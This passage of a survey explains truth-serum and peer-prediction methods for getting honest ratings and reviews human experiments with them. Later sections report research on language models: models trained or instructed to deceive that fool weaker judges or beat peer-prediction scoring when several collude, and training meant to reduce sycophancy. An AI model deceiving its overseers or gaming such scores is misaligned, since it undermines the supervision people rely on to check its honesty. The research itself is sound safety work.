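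Raters may also infer in the same direction but by different amounts. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume everyone updates identically, and say they know of no setting where this is reasonable. They do think a common prior can be assumed in many practical settings. Lehmann is more doubtful, because public datasets show that respondents often have very different priors. The vicarious offence study suggests that this would be a problem on divisive subjects, because its political groups had quite different ideas of what other people find offensive.

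A project can partly check these assumptions with its own data. If they hold exactly, everyone who gives the same verdict should make the same prediction. Lehmann notes that no study has reported this check. Real raters would never pass it perfectly, but a project could look for two clusters of predictions among those who said "wrong", which might indicate two different reasons for that verdict.

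### When the incentive is too weak

Honesty can be the best strategy under the Bayesian truth serum and still score only slightly better than lying. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* describes two conditions Prelec identified in which this advantage shrinks towards zero: people give the same answer for different reasons, or they already have public information about how opinion divides.

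For example, a rater who has seen a poll of a thousand people learns almost nothing about other people's answers from her own verdict. By Dawes's formula, it moves her estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about 17 points for a rater who knows nothing about others' answers. If all the raters have seen the poll, their predictions will be close to it, and every answer will have an information score near zero. BTS should therefore give a stronger incentive to answer honestly on an unfamiliar personal dilemma than on abortion or capital punishment, where polls are common. But raters may be most tempted to misreport on famous controversies like these.

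### Peer prediction with a known prior

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed a method that doesn't ask raters for predictions. They called it *peer prediction*, a name now used for all methods that score people's reports against other people's reports.

Their example is a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. Someone who has had a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If she were paid for agreement, she would report a good experience. Peer prediction removes this temptation as follows:

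1. The buyer reports "good" or "bad".
2. The organiser uses her report to calculate the probability that another buyer will report "good". This is 71% if she said "good" and 54% if she said "bad".
3. The organiser compares that forecast with another buyer's actual report and pays her the logarithmic score.

After a bad experience, her expected score is −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies. The forecast already accounts for good experiences being common, so she has no reason to adjust her report for it.

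The organiser can also multiply all the payments by a constant. Miller and colleagues show that a large enough constant makes the payments outweigh any fixed benefit a rater would get from giving a particular answer. In principle, the organiser of a moral labelling project could use this to offset a rater's wish to look respectable, given a rough estimate of how much looking respectable is worth to her.

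The main difficulty is that the organiser has to know the prior, here the 50%, 85% and 45% figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings, and modelling groups of raters separately if their tastes differ. A shop with years of reviews can do this, but a project labelling new kinds of moral scenario has no past ratings to use. BTS avoids the need for them by asking raters to predict how others will answer.

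A second difficulty arises when a rater knows something relevant that the form doesn't ask for. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an economist on a funding panel has her own opinion of a proposal and some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If she can report only her opinion, she may distort it to make the organiser's forecast of the computer scientists' reports more accurate. A rater who has read that most people condemn snooping would be in the same position. Miller and colleagues recommend asking separately about anything that would help predict the next report.

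### A version for three raters

BTS works without the organiser knowing the prior, but it needs a large group. The required size depends on that prior, so the organiser can't tell in advance how many people are enough. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, revised from their 2012 conference paper) gives an example in which BTS fails with three people.

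Restated as moral verdicts, their example has a 70% chance that each person says "wrong" with probability 0.8, and a 30% chance that each says it with probability 0.1. A rater who thinks the act is wrong should predict that 76% of the others will say "wrong". In a very large group, her expected score is 0.19 if she answers honestly and −0.24 if she says "acceptable". In a group of three, she does better by lying, with an expected score of +0.30 compared with −0.45 for honesty.

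The reversal happens because each part of her score uses a vote share based on only one other person's vote. To avoid shares of zero, BTS for finite groups adjusts the share towards one half. If that other person says "wrong", the adjusted share of "wrong" is 67%, which is below the prediction of 76%. "Acceptable" then looks more common than predicted even though nobody has chosen it.

A rater's score can also be minus infinity if they predict a share of exactly 0% or 100%, as people often do. An organiser can prevent this by limiting how extreme predictions can be.

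Witkowski and Parkes's *robust* BTS asks the same two questions but scores the verdict differently. To score Ann, for example, the organiser picks two other raters, Ben and Cara.

1. The organiser takes Ben's prediction of the share who will say "wrong", say 70%.
2. It measures how far that is from the nearer end of the scale. Here the distance is 30 points, to 100%.
3. If Ann said "wrong", the organiser moves Ben's prediction up by that distance, to 100%. If she said "acceptable", it moves the prediction down by the same distance, to 40%.
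4. It scores this adjusted forecast, y, against Cara's verdict, using a proper scoring rule called the *quadratic* rule. The score is 2y − y² if Cara said "wrong" and 1 − y² if she said "acceptable".
5. It scores Ann's own prediction against Cara's verdict with the same rule, and adds the two scores.

The table gives Ann's score for her verdict.

| Ann's verdict | If Cara says "wrong" | If Cara says "acceptable" |
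|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Acceptable" | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The two verdicts have equal expected scores if the chance that Cara says "wrong" is exactly 70%, which was Ben's prediction. Ann does better by saying "wrong" if the chance is higher and "acceptable" if it is lower. This is because the quadratic rule always gives a higher expected score to the forecast closer to what the rater believes, and Ben's prediction is halfway between the two forecasts.

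Ann doesn't see Ben's prediction, but it reflects only the common prior and his own verdict. If she knew his verdict, she would have the same information plus her own verdict. Her estimate would then be higher than Ben's if she found the act wrong and lower if she found it acceptable. Answering honestly is therefore her best choice whatever Ben thinks. With the prior for which ordinary BTS failed, her expected score for the verdict is 0.79 if she honestly answers "wrong" and 0.66 if she falsely answers "acceptable".

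Robust BTS works for any group of three or more, and total scores always lie between 0 and 2, so no rater owes money. It suits projects with only a few raters per scenario. But it handles only two possible answers, which rules out the three-way question about the prison sentence. Lehmann describes later methods that allow more answers in small groups, though these are usually more complex. Robust BTS also still relies on the assumptions of a common prior and a shared inference. A rater who takes her own condemnation of an act as evidence that others approve would make a lower estimate than Ben, and would gain by answering "acceptable".

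### If everyone lies

These methods make honesty the best choice for a rater who expects other people to be honest. If she doesn't expect that, she may do as well by doing what the others do. For example, if every rater says "wrong" about every act and predicts that 100% will say it, the vote share equals the prediction, so everybody scores zero under BTS. Cvitanić and colleagues adopt the convention that an answer nobody gives or predicts also scores zero, so a lone dissenter gains nothing.

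Prelec responds with his second theorem, which states that no such equilibrium has a higher expected information score than honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain why in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showing that BTS in effect rewards raters for how much their answers reveal about other people's. An answer that never varies reveals nothing, and adding noise or merging two opinions into one can only reduce what an answer reveals. In the coin example, the expected information score before the toss is about 0.16 for honest people and zero for people who always say "heads".

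Whether a group earns more by being honest depends on α. If α is 1, scores always add up to zero, so raters can't jointly take money from the organiser or earn more by being honest. A lower α rewards an honest group, but it also lets raters gain by colluding. If everyone says "wrong" and predicts that only 1% will say it, each rater has an information score of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. With α at 0.5, the bad prediction lowers each rater's total by only 2.3. The scheme isn't an equilibrium, because any member could gain another 2.3 by secretly predicting 100%, so the colluders would have to trust one another.

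Some dishonest equilibria score as well as honesty. If everyone says "wrong" when they mean "acceptable" and vice versa, their answers carry as much information as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that no method of this kind can guarantee that honesty scores higher than such swaps unless the organiser knows the prior. They consider the swaps unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. Cvitanić and colleagues find that if scores add up to zero, every strict equilibrium of BTS is either honesty or a relabelling of it, and they expect people to settle on honesty.

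In a moral labelling project, a more realistic danger than raters swapping the labels is that they give the conventional answer every time, because they can do this without communicating. Each rater only has to suspect that the others will say what sounds respectable. They would all get higher information scores if they switched to honesty together, but none of them has a reason to switch alone.

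## Truth serums tested on people and used on language models

The theory of the Bayesian truth serum assumes that raters try to maximize their expected score, but in most experiments the researchers don't explain how the score works. Prelec suggested leaving out the formula and assuring respondents that honest answers earn the most. Researchers usually tell participants that MIT scientists have developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers, published in *Science*, and that the top-scoring third will receive a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It depends only on participants believing the announcement, so it would work equally well if the researchers never calculated a score.

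The announcement can also be false when the theory's assumptions fail. Lehmann mentions a study in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected rewards. In the earlier example of the thief's prison sentence, a rater who thought the sentence too harsh would have heard that honesty would raise her expected score, when it actually lowered it.

Explaining the rule in full may not be better. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different payment rule that was also designed to reward honest probabilities. Participants were given the correct probability and only had to report it. When they had full information about the payments, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

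### Answers that researchers can check

The best evidence that BTS makes people more honest comes from questions where researchers can tell when an answer is false. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, showed people brand names, scientific terms and similar items, and asked which ones they recognised. One-third of the items were invented foils. Participants paid by their BTS scores claimed to recognise fewer foils than participants paid a flat fee. In some experiments, participants also earned a little for every item they claimed to recognise. This payment led the flat-fee group to claim more foils, but it had almost no effect on participants who had heard the BTS announcement.

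One of the five experiments left out the announcement. Its 27 participants saw their BTS scores update after each answer and claimed fewer foils as the survey went on. They seem to have learned from the scores alone that false claims cost them money. This is some of the only direct evidence that the scoring rule itself affects behaviour, but the sample was very small.

Another of the experiments is closer to morality because it asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who really had to give the money donated 44%, while people answering hypothetically said 77% without BTS and 47% with it. Lehmann also describes a 2010 experiment by Barrage and Lee, in which students voted on donating funds to a public good. When the vote was real, 40% voted to donate, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. BTS reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and warning students about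 the bias worked just as well.

In 2017, Frank and colleagues asked thousands of online workers to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for reporting heads and high numbers. The BTS announcement reduced exaggeration. Showing some participants their scores after each report made little further difference.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec used BTS in 2012 to estimate how common questionable research practices are among psychologists. Other researchers often cite this survey as a promising use of BTS on a sensitive subject. But it couldn't test BTS as the foils did, because there was no record of what each psychologist had done. If more people admit to something under BTS, the extra admissions are probably honest, since few people falsely confess to misconduct. The same inference doesn't work for moral verdicts, because if more raters call an act acceptable under BTS, they may have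 stopped feigning a respectable view or started feigning a different one.

### Answers to moral questions

*Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) tested the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) on seven questions from published philosophy experiments. The questions covered the moral permissibility of torture, moral responsibility, modesty, freedom of choice, knowledge, truth and determinism. Of the 402 participants, 191 answered normally. The other 211 read the BTS announcement, predicted how others would answer each question, and could earn a £1 bonus on top of their £0.75 fee.

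The distribution of answers changed on four of the seven questions, but not on torture or moral responsibility. Some answers moved towards the middle of the scale and others towards the ends. The result depended on the statistical test. The main test treated the control group's answers as exact, although they came from a sample and so contained random error too. A test that allowed for error in both groups found changes on only two questions, and a third test found none.

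The BTS group differed from the control group in the announcement, the chance of a bonus and the prediction task, so this design could not show what had caused any change. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, separated the effects of these differences with a new sample of 706 people in Britain. They published the design and analysis plan before collecting the data, a format known as a registered report.

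| Condition | Participants | When they predicted others' answers | £1 bonus for the top third | What the bonus was said to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 178 | After giving all their own answers | No | – |
| Additional money | 185 | After giving all their own answers | Yes | "Quality" of answers |
| Prediction | 173 | Alongside each answer | No | – |
| BTS | 170 | Alongside each answer | Yes | Truthful and informative answers |

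The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the no-incentive group's on any of the seven questions, including the two moral ones, though the modesty question came very close to significance. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failure to replicate the 2021 result, but they warn that the study could have missed small effects.

The other comparisons provide little evidence that either the bonus or the prediction task changes answers. The bonus group did not differ from the no-incentive group on any question, and the prediction group differed from it only on the question about truth. The BTS group differed from the bonus group on moral responsibility and determinism, and from the prediction group on determinism. All these differences disappeared under the test that allowed for error in both groups.

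In a second registered report, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements about equality, sexism and attitudes to older people, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected people to hide their agreement with such statements, so they predicted that agreement would rise under BTS, but it clearly fell. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 among people paid a flat fee and about 23 in two BTS groups. One of these groups received part of its bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would really pay, but this made no difference.

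All three groups predicted other people's answers, so the prediction task can't explain the fall. It must come from the announcement, the bonus or both. People who learn that an algorithm is scoring their truthfulness may feel watched and give more respectable answers. Or the BTS answers may have been the honest ones, if people thought harder and found that they didn't agree with a statement. Neville and Williams also suggest that they themselves may have misjudged which answers sound respectable. For example, a young and educated sample might not be embarrassed to say that younger people are usually more productive at work.

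### The announcement, the money or the prediction?

Together, the experiments suggest that most of the truth serums' effect comes from the announcement. It reduced lying about coin flips even without feedback on scores, while the chance of a bonus for "quality" had no detectable effect on answers to philosophical questions. There is only weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own.

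The announcement has worked best where people had an obvious reason to lie, such as extra pay for reporting heads in a coin flip. An anonymous participant gains nothing by misreporting her view of torture, so there may have been little dishonesty for BTS to correct. This would explain the null result on the seven philosophical questions, but not the fall in agreement with prejudiced statements. Researchers who want to use the announcement in a labelling project should first try it on a random half of their raters. If the two halves give different verdicts, the researchers will still have to decide which half was more honest.

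A few experiments have tested the incentives by showing people how they would be paid. In 2014, Gao and colleagues had crowd workers play a peer prediction game over many rounds and showed them all the possible payments. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while those paid a fixed fee were more honest. Cheating was easy because the game was repeated and had only two possible reports. Honest workers only had to report what they had seen.

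A newer method called *peer betting* has done better. Respondents bet on how many others will give a certain answer, and researchers can infer respondents' own answers from their bets. Lehmann reports that Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments fully, without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. In one experiment, people paid this way put more effort into informing themselves than people paid a flat fee. In another, reported violations of safety guidance on infectious disease rose by 10%. However, a closely related method had no effect on honesty in a separate study.

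### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Training adjusts a language model towards whatever scores well, whether or not the model understands the scoring rule. A rule too complicated to explain to crowd workers can therefore still shape a model's behaviour.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score models when no one has the correct answers. The usual alternative is to have another model judge the answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker judge. Their method gives models three roles. For each question:

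1. Several *participant* models write answers.
2. One participant becomes the *source* and another the *target*. An *expert*, which can be a much smaller model, calculates how probable the target's answer is.
3. The expert sees the source's answer and recalculates the probability.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The roles rotate, and each participant's scores as a source are added up.

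If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 30%, the source scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, while an answer that lowers it from 20% to 10% scores about −0.69. Unlike BTS, the method doesn't ask participants to predict vote shares, and it works on long written answers. The expert can also earn a logarithmic score.

Their first theorem, which comes from earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu, assumes that all the models have a common prior. It is then an equilibrium for every participant and expert to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. As with BTS, this is because distorting an answer can't make it more informative about the other answers.

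The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each model's prior is instead a random draw from one population of priors, and the differences between them have limits. If there are enough participants and experts, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its behaviour. With n participants and m experts, it is enough that both n and m are at least

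16(I + L)/ε × ln( (I + L)/ε + A/δ ).

Here I limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L limits how far the priors differ, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If A = 2, I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. Smaller pools may work too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also requires the priors to be representative of the population, so a large pool of similar models doesn't help if the population is diverse.

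### What the scores detect

The experiments used far smaller pools. In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over low-scoring ones. Four copies of the original model, one with instructions to deceive, wrote the answers in these pairs, and the only expert had 135 million parameters. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and it did better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge.

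A second set of experiments tested whether scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies on the source, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a deceptive one than a strong expert, which can often work out the answer alone. The pattern has exceptions. For example, when the expert had three billion parameters and the participants seven billion, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on only 44% of questions.

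The method is vulnerable if many participants deceive. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, two deceivers still scored worse than the honest models, and results with three were mixed.

The link between high scores and correct answers also varied by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. They suggest that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. Moral verdicts seem more like the humanities than like mathematics, and they lack the answer keys that these humanities questions had.

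### A truth serum against sycophancy

The August 2026 paper *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses BTS itself as a training reward. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a false claim because the user believes it. The model responds 64 times to the same prompt, which contains a true-or-false question and the user's opinion, and each response counts as one respondent. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The training algorithm calculates a BTS score for every response and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

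Each response counts towards its own vote share, which matters because the group is small. Suppose a response is "true" and the best estimate is that 70% of the other 63 will be too. The expected share for all 64 is then 1/64 + 63/64 × 0.70, or about 70.5%. The prediction score alone would therefore favour predicting 70.5% over the honest estimate of 70%.

The information score has the opposite bias. Each prediction counts for 1/64 of the group's geometric mean, so a response that raises its prediction for its own answer makes that answer look slightly less surprising. With the two scores weighted equally, the part of the expected total that depends on the prediction y is

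0.7047 ln y + 0.2953 ln(1 − y) − 0.0156 ln y = 0.6891 ln y + 0.2953 ln(1 − y).

This is highest when y is 0.6891/(0.6891 + 0.2953), which is exactly 70%. The biases cancel for any group size, but the proof that sycophantic answers score lower than honest ones holds only for large enough groups. The proof also covers only averages over many questions, and it doesn't show that training will remove sycophancy.

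The main experiment used a three-billion-parameter model, with 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. Training on BTS scores reduced the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead reduced the share to about 5%. A simpler method, fine-tuning on examples whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion, reduced it to 1% with roughly one-eightieth of the computation, but it needs the correct answers.

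The benefit was much less consistent in other models. On the same test, three of the four others got worse, by three percentage points or less. The fourth improved by nine points, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of the model to keep. One of these models was much less sycophantic to begin with, so it had less room to improve. But in conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five models held their positions for longer on average, three of them significantly so. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

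It is also unclear which part of the reward produced the improvement. With the information score alone, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. The prediction score alone worked nearly as well as full BTS, even though it doesn't depend on the answer a response gives. One possible explanation is that the prompt discouraged the model from agreeing with the user by telling it that it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected. If so, part of the effect came from telling the model about the reward, as seems to have happened with people.

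The researchers also tried other peer prediction rules. Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching on a rare answer, reduced sycophancy about as much as BTS. Robust BTS, which has stronger guarantees for small groups, did not reduce it. The researchers conjecture that rewards need to be larger for rare answers to reduce sycophancy, but they note that Robust BTS scores are also noisier, because each depends on only two other responses.

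### Sixty-four copies of one respondent

BTS rewards a model for giving the answer it believes, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model has learned a popular myth and repeats it in 90% of its responses, giving the correct answer in the other 10%. In every response, it predicts that 75% of responses will repeat the myth. The myth's information score is ln(0.90/0.75), or +0.18, while the correct answer gets ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92. Training on these scores would make the correct answer even rarer. The sycophancy paper acknowledges that its reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

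Human raters can share mistakes too, but sixty-four responses from one model all come from the same training. They provide no more evidence about the world than one respondent could, though they provide plenty about what that model tends to say. Copies of a model fit the assumption of a shared prior unusually well, so the honesty theorems may apply to them better than to people. The shared prior also makes their agreement less useful as evidence of truth.

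Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception test with models from three developers, making half the models honest and half deceptive, and found a similar pattern. The scores therefore probably don't just reward resemblance to an honest majority, but the models could still share mistakes they learned from similar text. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warned in 2026 that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions. The sycophancy paper cites this as a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement, but in the myth example the shared misconception is also the surprisingly common answer.

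Asking a model what "people" think about a moral question and scoring the prediction against the model's own responses creates another problem. Suppose 95% of a model's responses say it is wrong to read a partner's messages, and every response correctly predicts that 60% of people would call it wrong. "Wrong" then gets an information score of +0.46 and "acceptable" gets −2.08, only because the model's responses agree with each other more than people do. The prediction score penalises the accurate forecast of human opinion and would push it towards 95%. A developer who wants a model to represent both its own verdicts and the public's should ask for two predictions, one of the model's responses and one of people's, and check the second against votes from real people.

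## Choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted

The Bayesian truth serum compares an answer's vote share with its predicted share in order to pay individual raters. The same comparison can also choose an answer for the whole group. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people voted for another one. They call it the *surprisingly popular* (SP) answer. For a question with two possible answers, the organiser:

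1. asks each respondent for her own answer;
2. asks each respondent what percentage of people will give each answer;
3. calculates the vote share of each answer and the ordinary average of the predictions for it;
4. picks the answer whose vote share is higher than its average prediction.

The vote shares for the two answers add up to 100%, and so do the average predictions, so if one answer gets more votes than predicted, the other must get fewer than predicted.

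The rule includes no payments to raters, which leaves it open to manipulation. In the running scenario, a rater who wants "wrong" to win can pretend to expect few "wrong" votes. If all hundred raters had predicted 72% and seventeen of them switched to 0%, the average would drop to just under 60% and "wrong" would become the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents by their BTS scores to discourage this. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) presents a truthful voting method for people who have preferences about the outcome as well as information, as many raters would on a moral question.

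### Two questions with identical votes

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most people also say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and they are right. Prelec and colleagues use simple models of these two questions to show why no method of counting votes, even one that weights them by confidence, can distinguish the two cases.

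In each model, every respondent has one private piece of evidence, which works like the toss of a coin whose bias depends on the true answer. Respondents know how likely each answer was before the toss and the bias of each possible coin, but not which coin they are tossing.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that the answer is yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share who vote yes if the answer is yes | 20/21 | 2/3 |
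| Share who vote yes if the answer is no | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share who vote yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Bayes' rule gives each voter's confidence in her own answer. For Philadelphia:

- yes voters: (7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3;
- no voters: (5/12 × 1/3) / (5/12 × 1/3 + 7/12 × 1/21) = 5/6.

For Columbia:

- yes voters: (1/3 × 2/3) / (1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/6) = 2/3;
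- no voters: (2/3 × 5/6) / (2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 5/6.

An organiser who collects votes and confidences therefore gets the same data for both questions. Any formula that uses only these data must give the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that, however many ideal respondents there are, their votes and confidences are compatible with any possible answer being correct, given suitable initial probabilities and coins.

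Predictions separate the two questions. A respondent who isn't sure of the answer predicts a share somewhere between the two that she thinks possible, weighted by her confidence in each. The predicted shares of yes votes are:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes voters predict | 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 | 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2 |
| No voters predict | 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7 | 1/6 × 2/3 + 5/6 × 1/6 = 1/4 |
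| Average prediction | 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21 | 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 |

For Philadelphia, 67% vote yes, but the average prediction is 81%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly chooses it. For Columbia, 67% also vote yes, but the average prediction is only 42%, so the rule correctly chooses "yes".

### Why it works, and where the guarantee stops

The proof for two possible answers is short.

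1. People who vote for an answer think it more probable than people who vote against it do. It follows that an answer gets more votes if it is true than it would have got if it were false.
2. Each respondent's prediction lies between those two shares. For the true answer, the actual share is the higher of the two, so nobody predicts too high a share and everyone who has any doubt predicts too low a share.
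3. The average prediction for the true answer is therefore below its actual share, unless everybody votes for it.

The average prediction of the vote for the true answer is still too low if people skip the full calculation and simply predict the votes in whichever world they think more likely. People who are right about the world predict accurately, and the rest underestimate the vote for the true answer.

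With three or more answers, the true one is still more popular than predicted, but others may be too. Prelec and colleagues then use *prediction-normalised votes*. To score an answer k, they take every possible answer i and divide the vote share that k's voters predict for i by the share that i's voters predict for k. They add up these ratios and multiply the sum by k's vote share. In the Philadelphia model, "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2 and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8. The true answer has the highest score, provided there is one kind of evidence for each answer and each answer's own voters think it more probable than anyone else does.

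Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, weaken these conditions by asking everyone for a probability and asking some respondents to forecast the average probability as well. In the Philadelphia model, a yes voter gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and expects the average to be about 59.5%, while a no voter gives it 1/6 and expects about 52.4%. Each forecast combines two unknowns, the average if the answer is yes and the average if it is no, weighted by the respondent's own probabilities. Solving the two equations gives an average of 64% if the answer is yes and 50% if it is no. The actual average is 50%, so the answer is no. With more possible answers, the organiser needs as many respondents who forecast the average as there are answers, and their beliefs must differ enough for the equations to have only one solution. In an experiment on forecasting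 price ranges for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, this method beat both majority voting and the SP rule.

### How it did on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies with 490 items in all. Three groups judged the same 50 statements about state capitals, and online workers judged 80 trivia statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were benign or malignant, and biopsies had already established the correct answers. Two other groups, art professionals and students with no art training, judged whether each of 90 artworks was priced above $30,000.

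Across all the items, the SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, although that difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports 290 items with confidence ratings, but the three studies that collected these ratings had 210 items in total, which is also the figure McCoy and Prelec give for the same data.

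The gain varied a lot by subject. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. Trivia respondents mostly predicted near-even splits. Their average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of items, compared with 22% in the other studies. Such predictions limit the rule, which can overturn a majority only when the majority's vote share is between 50% and its predicted share. If people predict 55%, almost any clear majority will exceed the prediction and stand. People who find the prediction too hard and write "50%" also push the result towards majority vote.

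The art prices show that a majority can be wrong even when each member guesses sensibly. Most artworks are cheap, so a low guess is reasonable for someone who doesn't recognise a piece. But everyone uses this same background knowledge, and a majority vote counts it once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Since respondents expected few votes for "expensive", the SP rule could choose it with only about 25% of the votes.

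The rule has done less well at forecasting. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) compared it with majority vote and confidence weighting on sports and elections, following plans they had registered in advance. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that each method predicted correctly.

| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority | Confidence-weighted | SP |
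|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 110 American elections, all online workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Same elections, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| Same elections, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

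The SP rule came first whenever the forecasters had shown that they knew the subject, but never by more than a few outcomes. It came last among the football students, most of whom knew little, and among people who merely called themselves experts on politics. A moral labelling project would struggle to identify knowledgeable raters, because no quiz with agreed answers measures moral knowledge.

### Later versions

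McCoy and Prelec turned the idea into a statistical model. It treats votes and predictions as noisy signs of which answer is true, and infers the probability of each answer from them. On the same 490 items, it made 27% fewer errors than majority vote, and its choices did not differ significantly from those of the SP rule. When they removed the predictions, the model agreed with the majority almost perfectly. Adding confidence ratings changed little.

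This model outputs a probability, so a project could store it as a fourth kind of soft label, alongside the vote share, the average credence and the average prediction. This label estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, assuming there is a correct answer and the raters have evidence about it.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the rule to ordering several options. Five options have 120 possible orderings, too many for anyone to predict a vote share for each. Machine Truth Serum applies the rule to groups of classifiers, instead of people, that vote on each item. Classifiers don't normally predict one another's votes, so additional models are trained to do so. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines the answers of several language models and finds that its own methods, which also use the relationships between the models' answers, beat both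 majority vote and the SP rule with rare exceptions.

### Attempts on evaluative questions

No published study appears to apply the SP rule to people's verdicts on moral scenarios. Prelec and colleagues recommend it for panels that judge artistic merit, but they tested it on price. Their art survey also included the evaluative version of the task, asking people to give each work a thumbs up or thumbs down and to predict other people's responses. They left those answers out of the paper. Without an answer key, they could have identified the surprisingly popular paintings but could not have shown that these were the good ones.

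*Beyond Majority Voting* comes a little closer, since one of its three test sets, UltraFeedback, consists of preferences between chatbot responses. But the "correct" answers there are recorded preferences, so a method that predicts them scores well whether or not they are right.

The economist Robin Hanson tried this informally in the blog post *Majoritarian Philosophy*. He used a survey that had asked professional philosophers for their views on thirty questions and for predictions of their colleagues' views. Hanson treated being more popular than predicted as one of four signs that a philosophical view is true. All four favoured moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts. Hanson had leaned against moral realism, and he concluded that he should seriously consider changing his mind.

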